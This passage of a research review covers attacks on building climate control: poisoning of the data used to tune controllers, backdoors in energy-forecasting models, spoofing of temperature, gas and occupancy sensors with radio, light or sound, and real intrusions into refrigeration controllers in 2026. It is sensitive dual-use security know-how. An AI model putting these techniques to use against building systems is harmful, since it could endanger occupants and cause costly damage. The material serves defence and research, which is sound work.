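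That last restriction may matter a great deal. In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) applied the same attack to a flexible mechanical transmission, a standard benchmark for control methods. When they changed both the commands and the sensor records, up to 88.9% of the controllers became unstable, meaning that their corrections made the errors grow. When they changed only the sensor records, by up to 5.7%, at most 0.2% became unstable. Random noise of a similar size had little effect. The commands had a looser limit of 20%, and a room responds far more slowly than a transmission. Still, the result suggests that owners should protect the log of commands as carefully as the sensor readings.

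### How a few points tilt a line

The effect of poisoning is easiest to see in ordinary regression, which fits a line to data. Suppose a building's control system learns from past records how much outdoor air a room needs for a given number of people, and the correct amount is 8 litres a second per person. Ten genuine records, two each for 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 people, lie exactly on the line y = 8x. Someone then adds two false records in which 25 people needed only 80 litres a second.

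The best-fitting line is now y = 30 + 5x. A full room of 25 people gets 155 litres a second instead of 200, and its CO2 settles about 645 ppm above the outdoor level instead of 500. A room with five people gets 55 litres a second instead of 40. Since small groups get too much air and large groups too little, total energy use may look normal.

Trimmed regression removes the points that fit worst and then fits the line again. In this example, the tilted line is off by 75 litres a second for the two false records and by at most 45 litres a second for the genuine ones. A simple version that drops two points therefore removes both false records, and the next fit gives y = 8x again.

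TRIM, the method that Jagielski and colleagues developed, repeats these steps until the selection settles. It looks for the parameters θ and the set I of n points that together minimise

Σ (y_i − f(x_i, θ))², summed over the points i in I

where f is the model's prediction and n is the number of points believed to be genuine. On data about health care, loans and house prices, calculated attacks increased the mean squared error of some models by a factor of more than 150. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of that of an unpoisoned model.

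The method needs the number of points to remove as an input. In the example, removing only one leaves a false record in place, and a full room still gets 14% too little air. Removing too many can discard genuine but unusual data. The next records removed in the example would be those for 25 people, even though errors do the most harm in a full room. A real building may have only a few records of a full room or an extreme heatwave, and trimming could remove them as if they were poisoned.

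Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) made this point about TRIM in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* and developed iTrim, which searches for the right number of points to remove. They found it effective on 26 datasets. Their attacker was more realistic than most because it did not know the type of model and had only a substitute dataset. The points it added made up 2% of the data. One of the datasets, used to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, came from 59 contributors, so 2% is about what one of them supplied. Adding that much poisoned data raised the median prediction error by 29%.

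An older method, Huber regression, limits the influence of points far from the line. Its error rose by less than 1% against the attack by Müller and colleagues. But Jagielski and colleagues tested attackers who knew more and calculated their points to mislead the model. They reported an error over a thousand times lower with TRIM than with Huber regression. A defence that works against crude false data may therefore fail against an attacker who has studied the model.

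### Poisoned forecasts and backdoors

Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, tested poisoning on models that predict the electricity use of household appliances. The data came from a low-energy house with temperature and humidity sensors in its rooms. The attacker could alter readings on their way to the server and then add false points during training. A model trained on clean data predicted one true value of 580 watt-hours almost exactly. With 10% of the data poisoned, the prediction changed by up to 287.96%.

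That figure is doubtful. Apart from rounding, each of the 18 published results for poisoning rates from 5 to 10% equals the result for 4% plus the result for a rate four percentage points lower. For example, the highest figure is the sum of 118.17% at a rate of 4% and 169.79% at a rate of 6%. Results from separate experiments would not add up so neatly, so somebody probably calculated these values instead of measuring them. The results for 1 to 4% don't have this problem. At 4%, the three models' predictions changed by 95 to 118%, which is still a severe error.

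In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the trained model. An intruder on the server might learn all three, but someone who had compromised one appliance would not. The TRIM defence brought the error back to within 1% of the clean model's. A separate defence handled readings altered on the way to the server. Readings from the same house tend to rise and fall together, and the defence used this pattern to detect a few false ones. It reduced the error considerably but became less effective as the share of false data grew.

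Electricity companies face the same problem on a larger scale. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes work by Liang and colleagues in which false load data, false temperatures or both misled load forecasts even though detectors were in place. Inflating records of past demand generally makes a model overestimate future demand, according to *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025). A building that relied on such a forecast might start cooling too early or buy power it did not need.

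Most newer research on forecasts concerns backdoors. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. *BACKTIME* (2024) brought backdoors to models that forecast several related quantities at once, and *BadTime* (2025) extended them to longer-range forecasts. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the attacker has full access to the training data but does not know what kind of model the data's owner will train. Such an attacker could be a supplier of public or commercial datasets, including records of power consumption. *Mind the Intention* (2026) designs the false forecasts around the decisions that operators of electricity distribution networks base on them.

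To use a backdoor, an attacker has to poison the training data and later put the trigger into the live input. A dataset supplier with no connection to the building could only poison the data. An insider could do both, but might find it easier to falsify the sensor readings directly.

None of these experiments concerns occupancy sensing. The closest work, *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024), attacks a trained model by disturbing the radio signals it receives, without altering its training data. No one has therefore tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in an occupancy model. A trigger that made the model count a full classroom as empty could shut off most of the room's outdoor air, unless the building also checked CO2 or enforced a minimum flow.

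### One bad participant among many

In *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (2022), Gunn, Jang and colleagues poisoned an RL agent that set electricity prices for microgrids, small local networks whose members both use and generate power. The agent used records from the microgrids' controllers to estimate which way to adjust its pricing. To reverse that estimate, the attack changed the records from a small fraction of the controllers. Smaller changes greatly slowed the agent's learning, and larger ones made it operate at a loss. Members also paid more and used their batteries less, and peak demand rose.

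This attacker is fairly plausible, since a participant supplies its own data and doesn't have to break into anyone else's system. Working out which changes would reverse the estimate is harder, and would take some knowledge of how the agent learns.

A few participants can have this much effect because a plain average gives extreme values a lot of weight. Suppose ten buildings train a shared controller, and nine propose raising one of its parameters by 2 while the tenth proposes lowering it by 30. The average is −1.2, so the parameter moves the wrong way, whereas the median is 2. Replacing the average with a median or a similar rule is called robust aggregation. Gunn and colleagues used a related defence, which removes the records with the most influence on the estimate before the agent learns from them.

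*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that aims for a chosen loss of accuracy, such as 10%, and controls how quickly the model gets there. A robust aggregation rule is more likely to detect rapid poisoning, so the attacker can slow down to avoid being caught. Robust aggregation also has a drawback when the buildings differ. If nine are offices and the tenth is a hospital, the hospital's genuine proposals may look like an attack, and a controller trained without them could work badly for the hospital.

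### Trusted records and trial runs

Trimming and robust aggregation both depend on false data looking different from genuine data. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that the two can be indistinguishable. For example, two buildings might differ only in whether heat from a neighbouring room affects one room's temperature readings. An attacker who subtracts that effect from the records of the building where it occurs makes them identical to genuine records from the other building, so no test of the records alone could reveal the change.

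The proof assumes the attacker knows everything and can alter the unprotected records without limit, which Shinohara and colleagues call unrealistic. It also assumes the defender knows nothing about how the system behaves. A building's engineers usually know something, such as the CO2 balance for a room of a given size, and can reject records that contradict it. But *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) shows that an attacker can significantly distort a model learned from noisy data while passing statistical tests.

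Shinohara and colleagues conclude from the worst case that if a controller must never exceed a limit on some quantity, the past records of that quantity should be kept in protected storage. A building with a firm CO2 limit, for example, would protect its CO2 records. Their controller starts with only the protected records and adds small random variations to its commands. It uses live readings to learn how the other quantities depend on the protected ones, then reconstructs what the unprotected records should have contained. Comparing this reconstruction with the stored records exposes the poisoning. The method requires accurate live readings and a system without random disturbances, and the researchers tested it on a simulated pendulum. In a real building, open windows and changing occupancy would make the reconstruction much less exact.

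Data provenance, a record of where data came from and when and how it arrived, helps owners remove poisoned readings after an attack. If an owner discovers an intrusion that lasted from 3 to 9 March, they can use the record to identify which readings to delete before retraining. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes that devices supply proof that they ran the expected software. Such proof would expose tampering inside a device, but not a heater placed beside its sensor. None of the experiments on buildings measured how much provenance records would reduce the damage.

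An owner can also test a retuned controller in simulation before giving it control, and keep the old one if it fails. The KTH researchers ran their two-week simulations to measure performance, but a similar trial could serve as this safety check. The controllers that were 5 °C off failed the researchers' standard. The trial would be less useful for checking ventilation, because it simulated one resident in winter, which shows little about how a controller would handle a crowded room in July. The simulation must also be built from data that the attacker could not alter, or it may contain the same errors as the controller. Even a realistic trial could miss a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

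## Laboratory tests of physical sensors

Protected records and trial runs work only if the sensors measured the room correctly, and encryption has the same weakness. In a typical temperature or gas sensor, a sensing element responds to the air with a tiny voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes noise, and a converter turns the result into a number. Software can encrypt the number only after this conversion. In their review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore treat encryption as protection for a reading in transit.

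Most laboratory work on sensor spoofing uses light, sound or radio interference to make the electronics produce false readings, but changing the air around the sensor takes less skill.

### Changing the air

*Sensor-based Proximity Detection in the Face of Active Adversaries* (2015) describes tests in which researchers changed the conditions right around several small sensors. When they released carbon monoxide beside a gas sensor, the reading jumped at once and then took a while to return to normal. They also changed the pressure at another sensor enough to shift its calculated altitude by 10 to 11 metres.

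A CO2 reading is likewise easier to raise than to lower. Exhaled breath contains about 36,000 ppm. In a room at 1,000 ppm, breath would need to make up only 1.7% of the air at the sensor to raise the reading by 580 ppm, enough to make the controller in the classroom example run the ventilation at full capacity. Lowering the reading, which would deprive the occupants of fresh air, is harder because a drop of 300 ppm would require more than half of the air at the sensor to be outdoor air.

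A cover slows the exchange of air between the sensor and the room. The sensor keeps measuring the air trapped around it, so its reading lags when people arrive. Anyone who looks can see covers, heaters and similar devices, and a second sensor across the room would give a different reading.

### Radio interference and temperature readings

Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, aimed radio interference at temperature sensors and at equipment that relies on them. A sensor's wires can act as an antenna and pick up a rapidly alternating voltage. This should average out to zero, but the transistors in an amplifier don't respond in exact proportion to voltage. Part of their response follows the square of the voltage, which is never negative and so does not average out. It leaves a steady shift in the current:

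ΔI = (V/V_T)² × I_C/4

V is the size of the alternating voltage, I_C is the transistor's normal current, and V_T is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Later stages of the circuit can filter out the alternating part, but the steady part looks the same as a real temperature change. The reading can move up or down, depending on the signal.

Because the shift depends on V², it is proportional to the power that the wires receive. In open space, that power falls with the square of distance, so doubling the distance should cut the shift to a quarter. In one test, doubling the distance cut the shift only roughly in half. The researchers could raise an infant incubator's skin-temperature reading by 8.5 °C or lower it by 4.3 °C from 1 m away, and raise it by 4.2 °C or lower it by 1.8 °C from 2 m.

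The incubator's controller responded to the false readings as if they were real. When interference from up to 1.9 m away made the reading too low, the controller heated the cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When interference from 1 m away made the reading too high, the cabin cooled from 36 to 29 °C. Interference from the next room, through a wall 15 cm thick with the incubator 10 cm from the other side, lowered the reading by 4.5 °C or raised it by 3.4 °C.

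No temperature alarm sounded in the heating or cooling attacks. One alarm compared the skin reading with the setpoint, but the researchers kept the false reading within 1 °C of the setpoint. A separate sensor would have triggered an alarm if the air had exceeded 38.5 °C, so the heating attack stopped there. There was no alarm for low temperature. The separate sensor limited the heating, which is a reason to give any room with vulnerable occupants an independent alarm for both heat and cold.

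Tu and colleagues tested three consumer controllers that switch heating or cooling on and off, which were the closest equipment in their study to room thermostats. Interference from 2 m away made one of them read up to 32.9 °C too high. That controller used a platinum sensing element, but when the researchers tested platinum elements with a different amplifier board, interference through the air produced no stable shift. The circuit around a sensing element can therefore matter more than the element itself, so an owner can't judge a thermostat's resistance to interference from the sensor type on its label.

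Equipment with an external probe was usually more susceptible, because the interference could enter through the wiring. Building sensors in ducts and on pipes often have long cables too, so they may share this weakness. A shift of 4 °C would be enough to produce the 17 °C winter room described earlier. But a room takes far longer to cool than an incubator, so the attacker would have to keep up the interference for hours.

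### Heating a gas sensor

Many gas sensors contain a thermometer because temperature affects their output. Morand, Boubrima and colleagues (2024), in *HeatPulse*, exploited this correction in a low-cost sensor for nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a pollutant from traffic and combustion. The sensor calculates the concentration, P, as

P = (V − V_0 − k(T − T_ref))/S

V is the voltage from the gas-sensing cell, V_0 is its voltage without NO2, T is the temperature from the separate thermometer, and T_ref is 25 °C. The constant k is the voltage change per degree, and S is the voltage change per part per billion (ppb) of NO2. The formula works only if the cell and the thermometer are at the same temperature. The researchers heated the cell with a focused beam of light from 30 cm away and left the thermometer at about 26 °C, so the correction did not account for the extra heat.

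Indoors, the reading rose by about 15 ppb within a minute, then settled about 1 ppb below the true level while the heating continued. When the heating stopped, the reading briefly dropped to about 15 ppb below the true level. Outdoors, the two brief errors were 11 and 9 ppb.

The effect could set off a pollution alarm or briefly hide a real peak, but it is poorly suited to controlling a ventilation system for hours because the lasting error was small. The brief drop would also be easy to notice in clean air. The true indoor level was about 5 ppb, so a reading 15 ppb lower would show an impossible negative concentration. Morand and colleagues write that the attack would work from farther away with a stronger source.

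### Infrared CO2 sensors

There appears to be no published spoofing test of the carbon dioxide (CO2) sensor, the most important sensor for demand-controlled ventilation. *A compensation model for an NDIR-based CO2 sensor* identifies non-dispersive infrared (NDIR) sensors as the dominant type in buildings. Researchers have studied the ordinary errors of these sensors. *An experimental evaluation of HVAC-grade carbon dioxide sensors*, for instance, sets out procedures for measuring how humidity, temperature and pressure affect them. Such tests do not show how a sensor responds when someone tries to falsify its reading.

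In an NDIR sensor, CO2 absorbs infrared light according to

I = I_0 e^(−aCL)

where I_0 is the intensity without CO2, I is the intensity that reaches the detector, C is the CO2 concentration, L is the length of the light's path and a is a constant. More CO2 means less light at the detector. Anything that increased the detector's signal would therefore lower the calculated CO2, and anything that reduced the signal would raise it.

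The amplifier result could carry over, because the detector's signal is weak and the circuit has to amplify it. The heating result might carry over if one part of the sensor warmed up but the part that measures temperature for the correction did not. *A compensation model for an NDIR-based CO2 sensor* reports that water vapour interferes with the measurement, so damp air beside the sensor could also cause an error, even if the CO2 level were normal. The size of these effects is unknown. At 20 cm, the incubator's air-temperature reading moved by only about 1.5 °C, far less than its skin-temperature reading, so results can differ greatly even between two sensors in one device.

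A photoacoustic CO2 sensor pulses light into the gas and uses a thin membrane to detect the resulting pressure waves. Xiao and colleagues predict, but do not demonstrate, that photoacoustic infrared detectors are likely to be susceptible to light and electromagnetic interference, because their membranes are exposed and often poorly shielded.

### False and hidden occupants

Attacks on occupancy sensors can create false people or hide real ones, and the evidence for each differs widely between types of sensor.

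There also appears to be no bench test of spoofing passive infrared motion detectors, probably the most familiar type. *Modelling and Optimisation of Resource Usage in an IoT Enabled Smart Campus* (2021) reports that, even without an attack, they need a clear line of sight and can't separate several people who pass at the same time. *Are Home Security Systems Reliable?* (2023) reports that a flood of radio messages from up to 40 m away stopped a home motion sensor from sensing at all. That attack hides people by targeting the sensor's communications rather than its infrared element.

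The main result for cameras is about hiding people. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sent interference through the ground wire that electrical devices share for safety. Voltage regulators did not remove it, because they act on the difference between the supply and ground wires. In the camera, the interference passed from the ground wire to a nearby signal wire and put stripes across the picture.

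With the stripes present, software that detects objects and people failed in 75.5 to 100% of attempts on eight camera models. Face-detection software failed in 59.7 to 99%. The first range is more relevant to ventilation, since a people counter doesn't need to find faces. Jiang and colleagues report interference with cameras and microphones at up to 15 m. They did not try to make the software detect people who weren't there.

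The attacker needs a socket on the same wiring and knowledge of the camera model. The researchers used a test network instead of a building's live wiring, and their tests between rooms used a microphone system. A person could easily see the stripes, but there may be nobody watching a camera that only counts people. The researchers also made one motion sensor report movement, but they elsewhere call that model a distance sensor, so this result is not evidence about infrared motion detectors.

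Radar provides the clearest example of a sensor detecting people who are not there. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes RF-Protect, a privacy tool that adds false human reflections to radar data to confuse anyone tracking a home's residents. It can also imitate breathing movements, which some occupancy radars use to detect a person sitting still. Most other radar experiments concern cars. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), researchers have used tags and reflecting panels to create false objects or change their apparent distance and speed, and absorbing materials can alter what a radar detects. Many earlier methods required precise knowledge of the radar's internal settings or close synchronisation with it. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) presents the first such attack on radar in an unrestricted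 real-world setting. Car radars detect large objects on open roads, so these results are weak evidence about sensors in furnished offices.

In *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, radio interference reduced the accuracy of Wi-Fi sensing by 78.4% for locating people indoors, 79.6% for recognising their activities and 65.2% for monitoring their breathing. These figures don't measure whether the errors would make an occupied room look empty or an empty one look occupied. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) points out that a signal sent through the air is limited by how radio waves spread, by timing and by transmitter power. An attack that works on recorded data may therefore be impossible in a real room.

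*IRShield* (2021) describes a surface that hides people from Wi-Fi sensing. The surface keeps changing how it reflects radio waves, so an eavesdropper can't pick out the changes caused by a moving person. It cut the detection rate of a leading eavesdropping method to 5% or less without affecting Wi-Fi communication. If a building used similar sensing to control its ventilation, a tenant who installed such a surface for privacy might reduce their own fresh air. A tenant with a tool like RF-Protect might instead cause the building to ventilate an empty room. Either could happen without the tenant knowing that the building used those signals.

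Acoustic sensors emit sound too high for people to hear and measure the echoes. When someone moves towards or away from the sensor at speed v, the echo's frequency changes by about

Δf = 2fv/c

where f is the original frequency and c is the speed of sound. An attacker who adds a sound with the right change can therefore imitate movement. High-pitched sound fades quickly in air, which would normally force the attacker to stand close. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From One Form of Energy to Another*, avoided this limit with a laser. Its changing intensity heated and cooled the surface of the target device, and the resulting vibrations produced the sound there.

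Zhang and colleagues attacked sensing systems that recognise hand gestures and monitor breathing. Their method made the systems either fail or give false results chosen by the attacker, with an average success rate of 96.1% across tasks, even at 50 m. It needed a clear line of sight but no access to the system's genuine signal. Some smart speakers use similar sensing to detect whether someone is present, so faking an occupant seems feasible, but these experiments did not test room occupancy.

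### How common the weaknesses are

Testing sensors one attack at a time is slow, so in *PhyFuzz*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for weaknesses. They used fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a system many unusual inputs and looks for abnormal behaviour. Their equipment directed sound, laser light or radio waves at a sensor from 10 cm away and recorded the response. When a signal produced a new kind of error, the program kept it and tried variations. On average, this method found the full range of weaknesses 27 times as fast as stepping through frequencies in order.

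The tests found 46 vulnerabilities, six of them previously undisclosed, in 13 sensors of nine types. One of the two cameras showed no significant effect. The total counts steps of the same attack separately. For example, a combined humidity and temperature sensor has three entries, one for the way radio interference gets in and two for the ways the circuit then distorts the reading.

Many of the errors were small. The humidity and temperature sensor's reading moved by at most 1.2% of its range, and a light sensor's by 0.5%. But sound moved the reading of one accelerometer, which measures motion, by 27.2% of its range. The radio signals in these tests were weak, and stronger ones had larger effects on some sensors, so the small errors are not upper limits. Zheng and colleagues tested no CO2 sensor and excluded sensors that emit a signal and measure what comes back, such as radar.

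Xiao and colleagues group attacks in the wider field by how the false signal enters the sensor. An out-of-range attack uses the kind of signal the sensor is meant to measure, but at a strength or frequency outside its intended range. For example, a microphone can turn ultrasound into an audible voice. A cross-field attack uses a different kind of signal, such as laser light on a microphone or radio waves on a thermometer. The review leaves out changes to the air itself, because the sensor then works as intended.

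They write that nobody has yet used heat in a cross-field attack, partly because it is hard to deliver quickly from a distance. *HeatPulse* had done so the year before, although only from 30 cm. Their scheme still helps designers find gaps because it compares types of signal with parts of a sensor, showing which combinations researchers have exploited and which remain untested.

The review also scores attacks by the knowledge they require, their range, and the cost and size of the equipment. Radio interference through the air generally had a short range and required bulky, expensive equipment and knowledge of which frequencies affected the target. Interference through cables reached farther. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack, which can make it look more practical than it is.

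In ordinary product testing, manufacturers check whether electronics tolerate interference, but Xiao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both write that the tests cover too narrow a range of signals to reveal many of these weaknesses. A sensor can pass and still give false readings under a signal the tests didn't include.

### Shields, filters and second sensors

A metal enclosure can block radio interference, but most equipment needs openings. Interference got into the incubator despite its aluminium panels, and Tu and colleagues suggest that it entered through the control panel, sensor connections and ventilation holes. Interference sent from 1 m away also raised a laboratory oven's reading by 5.6 °C, even though the oven had metal panels and extra foil around most of its sensor wire. Shielding the wire can also create a new path for interference if the shield and the sensor are both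 connected to ground.

Air sensors are also difficult to shield because air must still reach them. A vent with bends can admit air while blocking a direct beam of light, but it cannot protect a sensor that takes measurements across a room. *Lightbox* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of smoke detectors that shine a beam across an open space. Enclosing the beam would keep out the smoke. For gas sensors, Morand and colleagues propose putting the cell and thermometer behind a shield with a small fan. The fan would spread any heat to the thermometer, making the unnatural temperature change detectable.

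Filters remove frequencies that the sensor doesn't need. To work against the amplifier attack, they must act before the alternating voltage becomes a steady one. Tu and colleagues found that common filters were not enough, partly because the two wires of a sensor are never perfectly matched. In the *PhyFuzz* tests, one of the four motion sensors had an analogue filter ahead of its converter. Sound moved that sensor's reading by at most 2.7% of its range, compared with 4.9 to 27.2% for the others. The filter probably helped, but the sensors also differed in other ways, and a narrow band of sound still got through.

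Adding a second sensor may not expose a false reading, because two similar sensors close together can be wrong in the same way. Tu and colleagues tested a metal chamber with two temperature sensors in different places, one behind an internal metal panel. Interference shifted both readings similarly and at the same time, so software that compared them would have found them in agreement. Xiao and colleagues add that interference through shared wiring can reach every duplicate sensor.

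Paired sensors are more useful when they are far apart and built differently. Two thermostats on opposite walls, with different circuits and separate wiring, are less likely to show the same error. In the NO2 test, the heat did not affect even the sensor's own thermometer, so a second gas cell out of the beam would have exposed the attack. Pairing requires more equipment to buy, install and calibrate, and Xiao and colleagues rate this kind of defence as high in both cost and maintenance.

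One cheaper idea in their review is a dummy sensor, which is as vulnerable to interference as the real sensor but cannot respond to the quantity being measured. Beside a temperature sensor, it could be a resistor whose value barely changes with temperature, wired in the same way. Its reading should stay steady as the room warms or cools, so if the reading moves, something is interfering with the circuit.

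Tu and colleagues built a more direct detector, which checks for radio signals at frequencies that could shift the temperature reading. It picked up an attack signal from 3 m away. This test is a proof of concept and does not establish how often phones or two-way radios would cause false alarms in a busy building.

### Challenge–response checks

A sensor that emits its own signal can test whether the returning signal is genuine. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) introduced a method called PyCRA, in which the sensor briefly stops transmitting at unpredictable times. A genuine echo disappears during the pause, so any signal the sensor still receives must come from somebody else.

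This works well against an attacker who transmits blindly, but a more capable one watches for the pause and stops transmitting too. The attacker's equipment always takes a little time to respond, so the sensor could in theory detect the delay. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that PyCRA fails against this attacker unless the sensor takes measurements at an impractically high rate. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* describes two related checks proposed for car radar. In one, the radar sends its beam in random directions, and in the other, it hops randomly between frequencies.

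An ordinary temperature sensor emits nothing, so this kind of check cannot work on it. It could in principle work on an infrared CO2 sensor, which has its own light source. If the detector registered light while the source was off, the reading would be suspect. The check would not reveal a change in the air, because the light would still come from the sensor itself.

In *Lightbox*, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise a sensor's own LED by the spectrum of its light, which differs slightly even between LEDs from the same production line. The network was over 99% accurate at detecting attempts to overwhelm the sensor or imitate its light, and did about as well against an attacker who combined a small number of light sources to copy the spectrum. A door counter that uses a beam of light could benefit from this check, but it would need extra hardware to measure the spectrum,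 and the network would have to be trained for each light source.

### From the bench to a building

The longest-range methods need special conditions, such as a clear view of the device for the 50 m acoustic attack and a connection to the same wiring for the 15 m camera attack. Tu and colleagues reported that the maximum distance at which radio interference could shift a temperature reading by half a degree ranged from 25 cm to about 16 m, depending on the device. They estimated the longest distances using the inverse-square law because their room was too small to test them.

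The effect of walls is even less certain. In the incubator test, interference passed through a wall, but the target was almost touching it. A concrete wall with steel reinforcement, or a row of metal cabinets, could give a different result. Reflections also matter. When Tu and colleagues moved their antenna, the most effective frequency changed slightly.

An attacker would therefore have to adjust the signal on site, which requires seeing its effect. This is easy with a thermostat that has a display, but not with a plain CO2 sensor on the ceiling. Practising on an identical sensor is of limited help. Zheng and colleagues found that the frequencies affecting two well-studied motion sensors did not fully match those in earlier research, and they suspect that differences between production batches are the cause.

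Time is another obstacle. *Sensor Security* (2022), a survey, describes an attacker who may be near the target only briefly, such as during a lunch break. That could be enough to trigger an alarm or ruin a measurement, but keeping a classroom poorly ventilated all morning would require the attacker to stay nearby or leave behind a device that someone might find.

None of these experiments tried to falsify the sensors of a whole floor at once. Different sensor models responded to different signals, so an attacker falsifying a mixture of sensors might need several transmitters, each adjusted separately. Even in one classroom, an attacker could need two kinds of interference at once if the controller used both CO2 and occupancy readings. Shared ground wiring could carry interference to many devices, but might not shift all their readings in the intended direction.

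## What surveys and incidents show about real buildings

Intruders who attack over a network don't have to get near a building or send signals through its walls. They only need a way in, and many building owners have left one open. The number of such owners is uncertain, partly because most figures come from companies that sell security products.

### Counting the weak points

Claroty (2025), one of those companies, published the largest count, which covered more than 467,000 building management and automation devices in 529 organisations, including property firms, shops, hotels, data centres, factories and health care providers. It found that 75% of the organisations had devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. The average organisation had almost 900 devices, and a single vulnerable one was enough to place it in the 75%. The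 figure also doesn't mean that anyone had attacked these organisations.

Claroty reports its most worrying figure, 51%, in two different ways. On its website, it reports that 51% of all the organisations have building systems with both an insecure internet connection and exploited flaws, including some linked to ransomware. In its press release, the 51% applies only to organisations with exploited flaws, which would make it about 38% of the total.

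In a survey by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body, 27% of people who manage buildings said their building had suffered a cyberattack in the previous 12 months, up from 16% a year earlier, according to ITPro's *UK firms are 'sleepwalking' into smart building cyber threats*. RICS has less to gain from alarming figures than a security vendor does. But ITPro gives neither the number of respondents nor a definition of an attack, so the 27% could include anything from a fraudulent email to an altered thermostat.

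Managers may also miss attacks. Help Net Security's *Your smart building isn’t so smart without security* notes that a failed air conditioner usually goes to the maintenance team, who treat it as a fault, and that many building systems keep no logs that anyone checks. It also mentions 13 flaws that Nozomi Networks, another security company, found in Niagara, a software platform that connects and controls HVAC, lighting and security systems. An intruder might use these flaws, but like Claroty's count, the finding doesn't measure how often that happens.

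Internet scans measure exposure more directly. On 11 October 2026, the scanning company Censys found 2,991 control panels reachable from the internet for refrigeration equipment made by the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, 1,825 of them in France, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*. Global Security Mag's *Nearly 13,000 exposed refrigeration services raise cybersecurity concerns for hospitals* reports that a broader scan by Forescout found nearly 13,000 exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries. A reachable panel may still have a strong password and current software, so these counts are an upper limit on how many of the scanned systems an intruder could easily enter from the internet.

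### Attacks on buildings before 2026

Publicly known attacks on building controls were rare when Dark Reading reviewed them after a series of incidents in 2021. In 2016, a flood of network traffic, known as a denial-of-service attack, hit the heating systems of two apartment buildings in Finland.

The 2021 incidents involved KNX, the protocol that Cash and colleagues later studied. In one, an engineering firm in Germany lost contact with hundreds of devices it had installed in an office building, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controls. Intruders had entered through a connection left open to the internet, wiped three-quarters of the devices and locked them with a password. For several weeks, people had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. Limes Security, a company the firm called in, recovered the password from the memory of one of the locked devices,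 and the system was running again half an hour later.

A second European firm then reported a very similar attack. It believed the intruders had used a network gateway that builders had installed during construction and forgotten to remove. The intruders left no ransom note and the devices kept no logs, so who they were and why they attacked are unclear. The intruders disabled the motion detectors instead of making them report false occupants, and everyone in the building could tell that something was wrong.

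### Refrigeration attacks in 2026

The attacks of 2026 did much more physical damage, mostly in supermarkets and cold stores. A refrigeration controller does much the same job as a thermostat, and some products do both. In *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*, Jacobs describes controllers from the American company Copeland that run freezers, HVAC and lighting.

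In May, intruders attacked a large food plant in Israel. They changed safety limits and passwords, disabled alerts and destroyed evidence, according to reporting by the US broadcaster NPR in KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026). An engineer smelled smoke and found the compressors ruined and the food spoiled. Production stopped for more than a week while the company waited for parts.

Freezers then failed at several US military grocery stores in August. According to MeriTalk, Reuters identified at least six affected stores from the stores' announcements, and an independent blogger counted at least nine. The Defense Department treated the failures as suspected hacking but has not publicly confirmed the cause.

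The largest attack began in France on the night of 11 October. It exploited defrosting, in which a freezer briefly warms its cooling coils to melt the ice on them. Entrevue's *Cyberattack on Intermarché, Leclerc and Super U* reports that the intruders forced this process to run continuously. Cox Media Group's *Hackers target freezers, cold storage in cyberattacks* (2026) cites a report in *Le Monde* that they lengthened the defrost cycle from one hour to eight hours so that alarms would not sound. Early counts of affected stores ranged from about 400 to 700, and the higher figure is about 7% of French supermarkets.

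Only some managers had warning. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* describes a store in Normandy where monitoring teams alerted the manager early in the morning. In Gradignan, near Bordeaux, the attack probably began at about 11 p.m., but nobody at the store knew until a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded at 4 a.m. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes the manager as saying that heat in a cold room had set off the sprinklers.

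The Normandy manager threw out €3,000 worth of food, which would come to €2.1 million if all 700 stores had lost as much. The chief executive of Intermarché, one of the chains, estimated national losses in the tens of millions, so some stores must have lost far more or his figure must include repairs and missed sales.

At the start of November, intruders attacked stores in at least nine European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In Estonia, they reached one store in the Selver chain, but its refrigeration contractor reacted quickly and prevented serious damage, as KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) reports. Estonia's cybersecurity authority had already warned store managers, so many were alert.

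The most detailed record comes from a refrigeration site that investigators have not named. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* summarises an analysis of the site's event log by Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about attacks. In the early hours of 2 November, intruders logged in with the factory password and read the settings of 31 devices. They then made 743 changes and sent commands to mute the alarms and lock the keypads that staff would have used to correct the settings on site.

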